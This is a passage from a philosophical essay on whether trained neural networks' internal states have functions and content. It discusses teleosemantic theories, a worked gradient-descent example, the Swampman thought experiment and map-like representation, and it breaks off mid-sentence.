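Shea supports the first premise by listing the natural processes that can stabilise what a system does. Besides natural selection and contribution to an organism's survival, he includes learning with feedback. Suppose a person in an experiment learns to press one key for one image and a second key for another, because correct presses earn points worth money. Her habit exists because earlier presses brought points, and this gives it a function that does not come from evolution. Even a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain acquires a new function, although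 the behaviour does not benefit its survival or its offspring.

Besides stabilisation, Shea's account requires that the system produce the outcome robustly, in response to various inputs and in various circumstances. He assigns functions to what the whole system does, not to its parts. His simplest example is a device that moves along a line to a charging point. One internal state correlates with the device's distance from a fixed point on the line, and another with the distance left to go. These correlations explain how the device reaches the charger, so the states represent those distances. If noise disturbs one of the states and the device stops in the wrong place, that state has misrepresented the distance. For an image classifier, the account would first assign a function to correct labelling, then assign content to the curve units for their part in it.

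Justin Garson reaches a similar position by broadening what counts as selection. In his generalised theory, a process can select by keeping some items and losing others, even if it copies none of them. The connections that a developing brain keeps while it loses others could then have functions. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this reasoning to language models. In their view, the function of a configuration of weights is the role it plays in reducing the loss, because the configurations that persist are those that reduce it.

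### One step of gradient descent

A small calculation tests the second premise. A detector has to tell wheels from fences. Its input $x_1$ is 1 when the picture contains a curve and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ does the same for shadows. The output is $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The target $t$ is $+1$ for a wheel and $-1$ for a fence, and the loss on one picture is

$$\ell = \max(0,\ 1 - t\,y).$$

Training averages this over all the pictures to get $L$, and then changes each weight by

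$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

The derivative with respect to each weight is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and the other stayed fixed. The step size $\eta$ is 0.8 here, and the weights start at the arbitrary values $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.2$.

| Pictures | Number | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel with curve and shadow | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
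| Wheel with curve only | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fence with curve and shadow | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fence with shadow only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fence with neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Curves appear in four wheels and one fence, so the derivative for $w_1$ is $-(4-1)/8 = -0.375$, and the step raises $w_1$ from 0.1 to 0.4. Shadows appear in two wheels and two fences, so the derivative for $w_2$ is zero and $w_2$ stays at 0.2. The average loss falls from 0.9625 to 0.85. Setting $w_1$ to zero would now raise the loss to 1, but setting $w_2$ to zero would not change it.

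The curve weight has its new value because responding to curves lowers the loss. The shadow weight changed only because shadows tend to occur with curves in these pictures. It makes the detector respond to shadows, and that response raises the probability of a curve from 5/8 to 3/4. The response therefore indicates curves on the probability-raising definition, and a probe could use it, but like the heart's noise, it has no selected function. If training continues on the same eight pictures, the shadow weight eventually falls to zero. By the fourth step, the wheels with shadows score above 1 and no longer affect the derivative, so only the two fences still change the shadow weight, and they lower it.

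More generally, a small step changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right)^2,$$

so each weight's share of the improvement depends on its own derivative. A weight that makes no difference does not move. Practical methods blur this a little, because many of them carry over part of the previous step or penalise large weights, but the second premise comes out well.

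Training can give a function to a shortcut in the same way that it gives one to a feature engineers hope for. Without the fence that has a shadow and no curve, shadows would have appeared in more wheels than fences, and the shadow weight would have grown as well. The network would then have come to respond to shadows because doing so lowered the loss, so responding to shadows would count as a function.

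### A single network without rivals

In evolution, variants exist side by side and some leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent changes a single network and computes each change before making it. The derivative gives the effect a slightly different weight would have, even though no network has yet had that weight. A defender of the selected-effects theory could therefore argue that the new weight exists because of a calculation, not because of anything it has done.

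Goldstein and Levinstein consider a closely related difference, that mutations are random while weight changes go in the direction of lower loss. They think it is irrelevant because both processes optimise something and so allow a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of a goal. But a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also minimises something, and its final position has no function. Shea's robustness condition excludes the marble because it does not adjust what it does to its circumstances, but a history of optimisation is still not enough by itself to give something a function.

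It is better to look at what happens after the change. Once the curve weight is 0.4, it contributes to the output for every picture with a curve. If that contribution did more harm than good, the next step would lower the weight, as eventually happened to the shadow weight. A calculation explains how the weight reached its value, but whether it lasts through thousands of later steps depends on its actual effects. Biologists treat the maintenance of traits in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selection continues after a trait has spread to a whole population, as long as selection still removes harmful mutations.

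Garson's theory also requires the retained items to belong to a population whose members fare differently. The weights of a layer might qualify, since they affect each other. The shadow weight, for example, lost its support when the growth of the curve weight carried the wheels with shadows past the mark. But every weight has a fixed place, and none can spread by displacing another. Engineers also train several versions of a network and keep the best, which is selection among variants in the plain sense. But this keeps or discards whole networks, so it is poor evidence for a function in any one unit.

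The weight of the objection depends on what else one wants to explain. Neander defines functions in terms of genes and ancestors, which excludes trained networks. Her definition would also exclude most of what an individual animal learns, but she offered it only for physiology. Anyone who thinks a person's learned habits and perceptual skills have functions needs a broader theory, such as Shea's, whose condition on learning does not require rivals.

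### Whose purposes the loss serves

The engineers who trained InceptionV1 wanted correct labels and chose a loss that would produce them. Shea accepts that deliberate design can give a system functions, but he sets those functions aside when he explains where content comes from, because they depend on the designer's state of mind. If the curve units get their function from the loss, and the engineers chose the loss, then perhaps people assigned the function, though less directly than they did with the fuel gauge.

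Experiments on animals have a similar structure. An experimenter decides that a macaque will get juice for reaching to a certain place, but the monkey's habit persists because of the juice. Shea adds that an explanation of a learned habit can stop at the reward and leave open why the reward reinforces anything. By the same reasoning, an explanation of the curve units could stop at the loss.

Juice reinforces a monkey's behavior because it meets needs that monkeys had before there were any experimenters. Even a rat that stimulates its own brain does so through a reward system that evolution built. By contrast, a low loss matters to a network only in the sense that somebody wrote a program to keep changing the weights until the loss is low.

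Still, the engineers chose what the network would do, not how it would do it. Someone who builds a thermostat picks a metal strip because it bends with the temperature, so she gives the strip its function. Nobody picked unit 379 to detect curves, and nobody knew that it did until researchers looked. The unit resembles a follicle in a sheep bred for thick wool. The breeder wanted the wool, but the follicle has its function even if he has never heard of follicles. On this view, the network's labelling has an assigned function, while the states that make the labelling possible have functions that no one gave them. A strict follower of Dretske can reply that the explanation still ends in somebody's purposes, but she would then have to say the same of the follicle, which seems hard to accept.

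### Predicting tokens or tracking the world

In the main phase of a language model's training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A state that lowers this loss has a function in predicting text, but it isn't obvious why that function should involve ostriches or the number of their legs.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, an article in *Mind & Language*, Mallory argues that word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words, are representations whose descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. He analyzes one algorithm in detail. Umeå University announced an earlier talk with the same title, which began from Word2Vec, a method that trains a word's vector by using it to predict nearby words.

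Mallory's framework is consumer-based, meaning that it determines a representation's content from its use. Shea illustrates Millikan's version of this idea with a traveller who tries to learn what "ugali" means by watching what people get when they order it in a café. The content is the condition that the user's response depends on for its success. In Word2Vec, the user of the vector for "ostrich" is the step that predicts neighbouring words. This step succeeds if "ostrich" does occur near the words that the vector implies, so the content need not involve birds. Mallory also calls embeddings pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe and direct, as *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* explains.

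A state that represents text could still be a sensory-level representation, because a sensory-level state may represent the stimulus rather than its source, and a language model's stimulus is text. But Word2Vec vectors are poor candidates, because a word's vector is the same in every sentence. It reflects how people generally use the word and contains no information about the particular passage. Activations in a transformer's later layers do depend on the passage, so Mallory's conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to them.

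Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can reach further than the text. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. The case for ultimate functions is strongest, in their view, for the later phase in which developers tune a model on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Direct preference optimisation, one of the standard methods, then minimises

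$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^{+}\mid q)}{\pi_0(a^{+}\mid q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a^{-}\mid q)}{\pi_0(a^{-}\mid q)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities and $\pi_0$ those of the model before tuning, $q$ is the question, $a^{+}$ is the preferred answer and $a^{-}$ the other one. Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in a linear probe, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift. Tuning favours internal states that make true answers more probable. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, such states acquire the function of tracking the facts, and they keep it even if the model sometimes gets the facts wrong.

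This formula depends on the world only through the judges' decision about which answer is $a^{+}$. If all the judges share a false belief, the loss falls when the model repeats it. So one could describe the selected function as tracking what judges accept, which is usually true. Biology has the same ambiguity. Toads with states that fire at small, dark, moving things caught more flies, and Neander holds that the states represent small, dark, moving things, although the food kept the toads alive. Preference tuning supplies a standard beyond word statistics, but the argument does not establish whether this standard is truth or approval.

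Grindrod, another philosopher, finds it odd that a comparatively marginal procedure should determine whether a network's states are about anything, since the main phase of training already produces impressive models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions, since many simple organisms have states with content.

They also argue, more tentatively, that the main phase can produce such functions on its own. People can describe a situation in a vast number of ways, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text with fewer resources than one that memorises the descriptions. Training should therefore favour tracking the situation. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that a system that tracks some physics can more easily predict the next word in a physics textbook. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT.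 Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a piece from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and strict rules. Othello also differs from most text because the list of moves fully determines the board, so a model can work out the board from its tokens alone. Text about ostriches does not determine how many legs a real ostrich has, and may be wrong about it. Othello-GPT is good evidence that prediction can select for states that track something hidden behind the tokens, but it does not test whether prediction can select for states that track a world the text might misdescribe. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) puts more weight on relations among words. It suggests that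 if model states do refer to things, they do so because human practices of referring have left relational traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations.

CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, is trained on batches of captioned pictures. Training raises the similarity between the vectors for each picture and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between mismatched pairs. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives CLIP's states functions that concern the world, because the only standard of success is the match between picture and caption. They also hold that a vision-language model such as LLaVA inherits its connection to the world from its language model, and that attaching a visual encoder adds nothing to that connection. If so, LLaVA's word "ostrich" might refer to ostriches even though its visual tokens for an ostrich do not.

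This treats the two kinds of training unevenly. If tracking the situation behind a text is an efficient way to predict the text, then tracking what was in front of the camera should be an efficient way to match photographs with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that nothing selects for more than the matching task needs, but the same is true of predicting tokens. A visual state could also be sensory without being about the scene. Having the function of indicating curves in the image would be enough, and both CLIP's matching task and InceptionV1's labelling task could plausibly give a state that function.

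### Following a feature through training

So far the claim that training kept the curve units for their effect rests on how training works in general. Researchers could test it for a particular unit, because they can save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. At each checkpoint they could measure the unit's tuning curve and the rise in the training loss when they silence the unit. They could also add up each weight's share of the improvement over all steps $s$,

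$$L_{\text{end}} - L_{\text{start}} \approx \sum_s \sum_i \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_{i,s}.$$

If training preserved the unit because it detects curves, silencing it should raise the loss from early in training, and the increase should come from pictures in which curves matter. Such an increase could still be a coincidence, so a stronger test would resume training from a halfway checkpoint, using pictures in which curves no longer help distinguish the labels. The unit should then weaken or change function. If it stayed the same, something other than its effect on the loss would have to explain why it persisted.

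Silencing a unit can also fail to reveal its function. If two units do the same thing, silencing only one may not impair the network, just as a person can lose one kidney without falling ill.

An experiment by Nanda and colleagues, described by Goldstein and Levinstein, comes close to what such a test needs. A small model learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Early in training it had memorised the training examples, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new sums too. It now added by placing the numbers on a circle and moving around it, and the memorising parts disappeared once this method was in place.

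If training penalised large weights, a likely reason it kept the circular method is that a general rule can work with smaller weights than a long list of stored answers. Accuracy on new sums can't be the reason, because training never used those sums, and the method wasn't needed for the training examples, which the memorising parts of the network already got right. A claim about a state's function has to cite the effect that led training to change the weights, which may differ from the effect that interests us.

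The same care applies to the "three" that Zhou and colleagues read from Qwen models given a picture of a three-legged ostrich. In most photographs the true count and the expected count agree. A state that indicates the true count could have lowered the loss on those pictures, and training could have kept it for that reason. It would then have the function of indicating number on the ostrich picture too, and the failure would lie in later layers that don't use it. But a later stage of training may have made the model rely on learned facts about ostriches instead, leaving the state unused. The state would then have lost its function, as an emu's wing has lost the function of flight because recent selection has not favoured it for flying. Comparing checkpoints from before and after that stage could show which happened.

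## Functions without the right history

The argument from training makes a state's function depend on its past. But most models run on computers other than the ones that trained them, and researchers sometimes set weights by hand or draw them at random. Philosophers have argued over a similar case since 1987, when Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles.

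Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by his words and has no thoughts. His reason, which Millikan (1996) quotes at the start of *On Swampkinds*, is that the replica cannot recognise anyone because he never knew anyone. Theories that ground content in past selection reach the same conclusion for a different reason. On these theories, Swampman's visual states have no functions or content because he has no ancestors whose past success would explain why he has those states. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, since Swampman steps around puddles just as Davidson would have done. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the content of AI systems, singles out the lack of an evolutionary history as a difficulty likely to matter for AI.

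### Two defences of history

David Papineau accepts that Swampman represents nothing. According to *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online forum post, he compares teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. Just as an imaginary liquid that looked and tasted like water would not refute that discovery, an imaginary creature that behaves as if it had representations does not refute a theory of what representations have turned out to be.

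Peter Schulte objected that this comparison is too quick. Being H₂O is what makes something water, because it explains how water behaves. Water also covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that does not make it water. History does not seem to explain representation in this way, because Swampman's present brain explains his behaviour as well as Davidson's brain explained his. In *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, Rama (2024) describes a related mistake, the phylogeny fallacy, which is using evolution to explain how something works now.

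Papineau replies that history explains why certain features occur together across a whole kind. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop, because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. He argues that representational systems form a kind in the same way. They recognise the same thing under varying conditions, build intermediate representations on the way to final ones, and adjust through conditioning. These features evolved together many times because selection favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances.

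This explains the pattern in animals well, but trained networks, including the one with the curve units, show part of the same pattern without natural selection. Either the pattern has a second source, or the relevant kind of selection includes training. Papineau's defence also relies on Swampman being imaginary. He accepts that if swamp creatures were common, selection would not be what representational systems have in common. Networks with unusual histories do exist, so they need separate treatment.

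Shea defends the history requirement by arguing that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, so content has nothing to explain in a system that can neither succeed nor fail. He imagines two machines assembled by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. A small change inside Catcher would make it behave like Misser. The altered Catcher's present dispositions would fit two descriptions, one on which it misjudges where objects are and another on which it judges correctly and succeeds at a new task. If whatever a system reliably did counted as success, a creature that reliably ate poisonous berries would count as succeeding when it ate them.

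If Catcher has instead already caught some objects, and feedback from these catches has tuned its movements, then missing is a failure, because catching stabilised its behaviour. Shea therefore holds that a swamp system begins without content but acquires it piece by piece as it learns. He limits this to simple systems and allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the start. Landau and Keren take his answer to mean that language models could have representations even without an evolutionary past.

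Millikan defends her view by arguing that Swampman does not belong to *Homo sapiens*, which is a historical kind, so generalisations about humans would be true of him only by luck. Shea replies that Swampman would fall off a cliff exactly as a human would. Some generalisations clearly carry over, so Millikan has to explain why those about content do not.

### Functions that need no past

Other philosophers keep the link between content and function but define functions without history. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) examines two of these theories. According to Bence Nanay, a heart has the function of pumping if pumping would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, which includes the organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction. A heart too damaged to pump still has this function, because pumping would still help. Timothy Schroeder defines functions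 in terms of regulation. On his view, a regulating system registers whether it has reached a goal state and keeps adjusting until it does, and whatever the system regulates has the function of doing what the system regulates it to do.

Bigelow and Pargetter held that a trait's functions are the effects that give an organism a propensity to succeed under natural selection. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, describe an account on which functions are regular contributions to biological goals such as survival, reproduction, development and helping. Organisational theories, such as Christensen and Bickhard's, start from the fact that a living thing must keep producing the conditions for its own existence. On these theories, the heart's function is to contribute to this process by supplying blood to the tissues that keep the heart alive. Thorpe (2025), in *Pluralistic Teleosemantics*,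 argues that we need both Bickhard's kind of representation and Millikan's.

Shea objects that theories based on future benefits produce too many functions, because almost any behaviour would help an organism in some circumstances. Shea also objects that a benefit that has not yet occurred cannot explain why the organism behaves as it does now. Paul Griffiths raised a different problem for theories based on survival. In several small Australian marsupial species, males put so much effort into a single mating season that their risk of death rises sharply. Their mating behaviour surely has a function, but it does not help them stay alive.

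Hundertmark poses a dilemma for ahistorical theories in general, starting from the dispositions they require. Schroeder's theory requires that whatever produces a visual representation be disposed to change it when it does not match the scene. Nanay's requires that whatever uses a representation be disposed to raise the organism's fitness when the representation carries the right information.

Whether something has a disposition can depend on its surroundings. A knight in armour is not vulnerable, although he would be without it. But a sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve under standard conditions, which do not include the film. A theorist must therefore decide whether an animal's body and environment affect whether its brain has the required disposition, as the armour does for the knight, or merely prevent the disposition from showing, as the film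 does for the sugar.

If they are like the armour, content is too easily lost. A blindfold stops the visual system from correcting its states, so on Schroeder's theory those states would lose their content. Yet people can have visual imagery and hallucinations in complete darkness. On Nanay's theory, an animal in a sheltered breeding programme might be unable to raise its fitness through its actions. It would then have no action-guiding representations, although it plainly acts.

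If the body and environment are like the film, a blindfolded subject's representations keep their content, but the theory needs an account of standard conditions. These presumably include working eyes, nerves connecting them to the brain, and light. Hundertmark argues that these conditions are standard because everything works as designed in them, and that design in organisms refers to past selection, which would make the theory depend on history after all.

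A defender could accept that states gain and lose content as circumstances change, which Hundertmark considers the least promising reply. She could also base functions on what things of a type do rather than on the dispositions of a single one, but she would then have to say what makes two hearts the same type without mentioning their ancestry. Or she could look for standard conditions that do not depend on history. Hundertmark's own example of superconductivity gives this option some support, since we judge whether aluminium is a superconductor by its behaviour near absolute zero, and no history of selection makes that temperature the standard one. Perhaps the standard conditions for a visual system are likewise those in which its states would best match the scene. This may allow too much, since the same tissue, connected differently, might have states that match sounds. For a network, the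 obvious standard conditions are inputs like those in its training, so they would again depend on history.

### Two senses of "optimised"

The forum post instead distinguishes historical from structural optimisation. Something is historically optimised if an actual process optimised it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it is optimised, whatever its origin. Swampman's first thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense. So is a patch of gas whose atoms happen for a moment to spell "1+1=2", as must have occurred somewhere in a large enough universe. A theory of meaning based on structural optimisation has to count the gas as meaningful, while one based on historical optimisation has to deny meaning to Swampman's first thoughts, although his brain would soon start to optimise them. The post treats both theories as reasonable options.

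James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objects that anyone who chooses the structural sense has abandoned teleosemantics, because history no longer constitutes content. He proposes that a state has content if one mechanism produces it and another uses it in the right way, whether or not anything optimised those mechanisms. Swampman has both mechanisms and the gas has neither, so the proposal correctly excludes the gas. But Diacoumis concedes that his view may not determine which mechanism fixes the content when several could count as the user. In theories based on selection, the user that took part in the selection can fix the content.

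### Six networks

One training step raised the curve weight of the small wheel-and-fence detector from 0.1 to 0.4 and left its shadow weight at 0.2. A second detector could start with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 by chance. If each weight is drawn at random from the 21 values between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1, this happens about once in 441 draws. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the probability of a random match is one in $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$, so a random twin of a large network is, like Swampman, only a thought experiment.

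The two detectors give the same output for every picture. Setting the curve weight to zero does the same harm in both, and another training step on the same pictures would raise that weight to 0.7 in both. The same reasoning applies at any size. If $h_l(x;\theta)$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ on input $x$ in a network with weights $\theta$, then

$$\theta = \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; h_l(x;\theta) = h_l(x;\theta') \quad \text{for every } l \text{ and } x.$$

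A probe or an ablation must give the same result in two networks that have identical weights but different histories. Only a record of where the weights came from can distinguish them.

The table shows whether, in each of six networks, a state that responds to curves has the natural function of indicating them. The middle column gives the answers under Shea's account, or under a selection theory broad enough to include training. If only natural selection can give a state a function, the answer is "no" for all six networks. The last column gives the answers under Diacoumis's proposal about producers and users.

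| Network | By training history | By present role |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights that equal trained ones | No | Yes |
| Trained weights copied to another machine | Yes | Yes |
| Student trained to imitate another model | Yes, as part of imitating it | Yes |
| Detector wired by hand | No, only an assigned function | Yes |
| Useful feature present before training | Only once training keeps it | Only if later layers use it |
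| Frozen model put to a new task | Yes, it keeps its old function | Depends on the new use |

A copy has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of what they did in training. If training had produced different weights, the copy would differ too, but the random twin would not. Millikan's functions pass down in this way because, according to Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, they depend on the effects for which selection favoured a thing's ancestors in a line of reproduction. Shea's definition fits copies less easily because it requires learning to have shaped the very system that has the function. Since nearly every model in use is a copy, the definition needs some way to cover them. One could count all copies as a single system, or use the provision Shea makes for behaviour that people pass on by imitation.

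In distillation, engineers train a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs, typically by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}).$$

The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so it may recognise wheels by different features. If it develops a curve unit, the unit has a function because it helped to lower this loss, which measures agreement with the teacher. If the teacher labels a shadowed fence a wheel, training rewards the student for doing the same, and a unit that helps it repeat the mistake is performing its function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly follows Shea in using training history to decide what counts as success for a language model.

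*Curve Circuits* describes a curve detector built by hand. Its function is unusually clear because its designers intended each weight to do a particular job, but those intentions also make the function assigned rather than natural. The hand-built unit has the same present role as a trained one. If further training preserved it because it lowered the loss, the unit would gain a natural function, even if its weights never changed.

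A similar change can happen to a feature that is present at random initialisation. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (2022) includes a proof that a wide enough random layer will probably contain units close to any given useful directions. For $r$ directions in an input space of $d$ dimensions, it is enough to have

$$m \ge 2\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon}\right)^{d}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

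units. With probability at least $1-\delta$, some unit then lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of each direction. For ten directions in ten dimensions, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to about 14.5 million units. The bound grows so quickly with $d$ that it gives no reason to expect curve detectors in an ordinary untrained network. But in the setting of the proof, training keeps a unit pointing in a useful direction once it is close enough. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) proposes more generally that gradient steps select and reinforce features that arose by chance.

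A unit that is useful by chance at initialization, and that training preserves, is like a lucky mutation, which has no function when it first appears but gains one when selection preserves it. If engineers instead freeze the random layer and train only the layers above it, the unit stays whether or not it is useful, so its usefulness does not explain why it is there. The connections that take input from the unit have a function because of their training history, but the unit itself only has a role in how the network works now.

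Suppose an engineer uses a frozen curve unit to find cracks in photographs of concrete, and it fires on the curved rim of a bucket. That response is wrong for a crack detector, though correct by the unit's original function of indicating curves. In Shea's parallel case, someone uses a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating after dark, giving it a designed function that can conflict with its evolved ones. If training history determines the unit's function, it still has the function of indicating curves, and finding cracks is the engineer's purpose. If its present role determines its content, connecting it to a crack alarm could change that content without changing any weights. Language models are harder to judge because people constantly give them new tasks. Many of these tasks fall outside the models' natural functions if training stabilised only particular kinds of answer, but few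 do if it stabilised something as general as following instructions.

The other ahistorical theories apply poorly to networks. None of the six networks has inclusive fitness or produces the conditions for its own existence. Shea, too, counts contributions to survival only in organisms, which he distinguishes from a car that monitors itself and repairs some faults. Schroeder's theory has the oddest result, that a curve unit would lose its function when training ended. Training detects errors and adjusts the weights, which resembles regulation, but once the weights are frozen, nothing corrects a unit that fires on a shadow.

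### When a sensory state needs a past

If a sensory state must have a natural function, and natural functions depend on history, then the trained detector's response to curves could be sensory while its random twin's is not. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of its origin, even though examining the paper would not reveal it. The other conditions mostly concern present structure, and a random twin would have the same map-like arrangement as the original and states just as independent of its linguistic outputs.

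How much the difference matters depends on what one wants to explain. Harding's tests apply equally to both detectors because the experimenter stipulates the task, and that is enough to find out which state causes a wrong label. But if the experimenter also sets the standard for when the state is wrong, that standard is not natural in Dretske's sense. History can provide a standard that does not depend on the experimenter, which is the best reason to keep history as a condition.

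The random twin is of little concern for the models in this debate. The Qwen models that Zhou and colleagues tested were trained, and any function that training gave to their "three" states remains when the models run on another machine.

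## Map-like representation

On a road map, each dot stands for a town, and the distances between dots stand for distances on the ground. A traveller can use the map to see which of two towns is nearer, even if nobody wrote that fact down. If a network arranges some of its activations this way, they could contain a lot of information about a scene that no single word or label contains.

Shea gives an exact definition of this kind of match, which he calls a structural correspondence. Let $V$ be a relation between vehicles $v_1, v_2, \dots$, such as dots on paper or activation vectors, and let $H$ be a relation between things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between $V$ and $H$ if and only if some function $f$ maps the vehicles onto the things so that, for every pair,

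$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

On a map where a centimetre stands for a kilometre, $V$ could be the relation "less than 5 centimetres apart" and $H$ the relation "less than 5 kilometres apart". Real cases fit the definition only approximately, which Shea allows, so researchers usually measure how closely they fit.

The claim that a network contains a map may mean only that such a correspondence exists. It may also mean that the network's states have a picture-like or analogue format, or that the network uses the correspondence to do something. Animal brains provide examples in which one of these claims can be true without another. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. The cells are not arranged in the brain the way the spots are arranged in space, but cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another,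 and the rat seems to use these links to plan short routes. The primary visual cortex is laid out like the retina, but neuroscientists dispute whether later processing depends on that layout.

### Why correspondence is cheap

Take four monkeys that form a dominance hierarchy, and any four pebbles. Pair each monkey with a pebble in any way you like. Now define a relation $V$ that holds between two pebbles exactly when the first pebble's monkey dominates the second's:

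$$V(v_i, v_j) := H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

The pebbles now correspond structurally to the hierarchy. The same method works for any structure and any set with enough members, so if correspondence were enough for representation, everything would represent almost everything else. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the mountains and rivers of India before colonial surveyors drew their maps.

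The usual reply is that only some relations count. Shea calls a correspondence exploitable if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to $V$, and $H$ and the things it relates matter for the system's tasks. The relation between the pebbles fails because nothing responds to it. $V$ must also exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles. Otherwise any look-up table would qualify, because one could define a relation between its entries by the outputs they produce. A correspondence determines content only if the system actually exploits it, meaning that the correspondence helps explain how the system succeeds at its tasks.

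These conditions exclude some cases that seem map-like. A honeybee's dance varies systematically with the direction of the nectar, so similar dances stand for similar directions. But according to Shea, a bee that follows a dance uses only the information that dance carries about direction, not the relations between dances. The rat's brain, by contrast, relies on the relations between place cells to tell a short route from a long one.

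The reply answers the pebble example, but it means that geometry alone cannot establish representation. Shea suggests a rough experimental test in which researchers vary the accuracy of the correspondence and see how much the system's success changes.

### Pictures, maps and analogue quantities

Philosophers often describe perception as having an iconic, or picture-like, format and thought a discursive, or sentence-like, format. Quilty-Dunn's *Perceptual Pluralism* explains the difference through two features of pictures. Parts of a picture stand for parts of what the whole picture shows. Each part also conveys several properties at once, so the patch that shows a collar gives its colour, texture and position together. In a sentence, the word "checkered" stands for a pattern without indicating where the pattern is or what has it, and the same word can be used in other sentences.

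Ned Block thinks that perception is iconic, but he does not require each part of an iconic representation to stand for a part of what is represented. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, quotes an example that Block takes from Christopher Peacocke. Suppose the firing rate of some neurons represents how long a sound lasts. A long duration contains shorter ones, but a rate of 50 spikes per second does not contain a rate of 17. Block therefore defines iconic format by three other conditions. The representations must respond to differences in the environment according to the size of those differences, changes in the representations must function to change what they represent by corresponding degrees, and relations among the representations must mirror relations among the properties they represent. A thermometer's column of mercury meets the last condition,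 since a higher column corresponds to a higher temperature.

Gross points out that Block also believes we perceive categories, such as faces, but one thing is not more of a face than another. Block could drop the reference to degrees and require only that the representations form a space that mirrors a space of properties. Speech sounds might meet this requirement, but it is hard to see what space the category "object" would belong to.

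Clarke (2021) argues from experiments in *Mapping the Visual Icon* that early vision is not picture-like in Quilty-Dunn's sense. People find the only grey line among differently coloured ones about as quickly in a large display as in a small one. But finding the only line that is both grey and horizontal takes longer as the display grows. A picture would show colour and orientation together at each place, so the combination ought to stand out too. People who briefly see a blue T, a green X and a red O also sometimes report a red T, as if they had registered colours and shapes separately and then combined them wrongly.

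Clarke proposes that early visual representations are "Analogue Maps", which are iconic because they have a cartographic structure. A map can mark that something red is at a place without showing its shape. Elisabeth Camp, who argued in 2007 that some thought is map-like, likewise emphasised that a map's symbols can be arbitrary even though their placement is not.

Quilty-Dunn objects to using iconic format as the mark of perception. He argues from experimental evidence that perception produces discursive representations of objects as well as iconic ones. He also allows that thought may contain iconic maps that belong to no particular sense. If he is right, iconic format is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be perceptual, and finding it in a network would be weaker evidence for a sensory-level representation than it first appears. Block's other marks of perception do not depend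 on iconic format.

### The format of an activation vector

A convolutional layer keeps the spatial layout of the image. Its output is a stack of grids, one for each filter, where $A_c(i,j)$ is the response of filter $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. If the image shifts right by the distance between two neighbouring filter positions, the responses shift one column right, except near the borders. A corner of the grids contains the responses to the corresponding corner of the image, so if the responses represent anything, parts of the grids represent parts of the image.

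But colours and edges can have separate grids. Someone could erase the responses to red without changing the responses to vertical edges, which makes the layer more like Clarke's map than a photograph. The next layer is also sensitive to how the cells are arranged, because each of its filters combines the values of neighbouring cells, so scrambling the cells would change the output. A convolutional layer therefore meets Shea's sensitivity condition by design, while it is still disputed whether the visual cortex does.

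A direction in a transformer's activations works differently. Suppose the activation vector $h$ for a city's name encodes longitude along a direction $w$, so that

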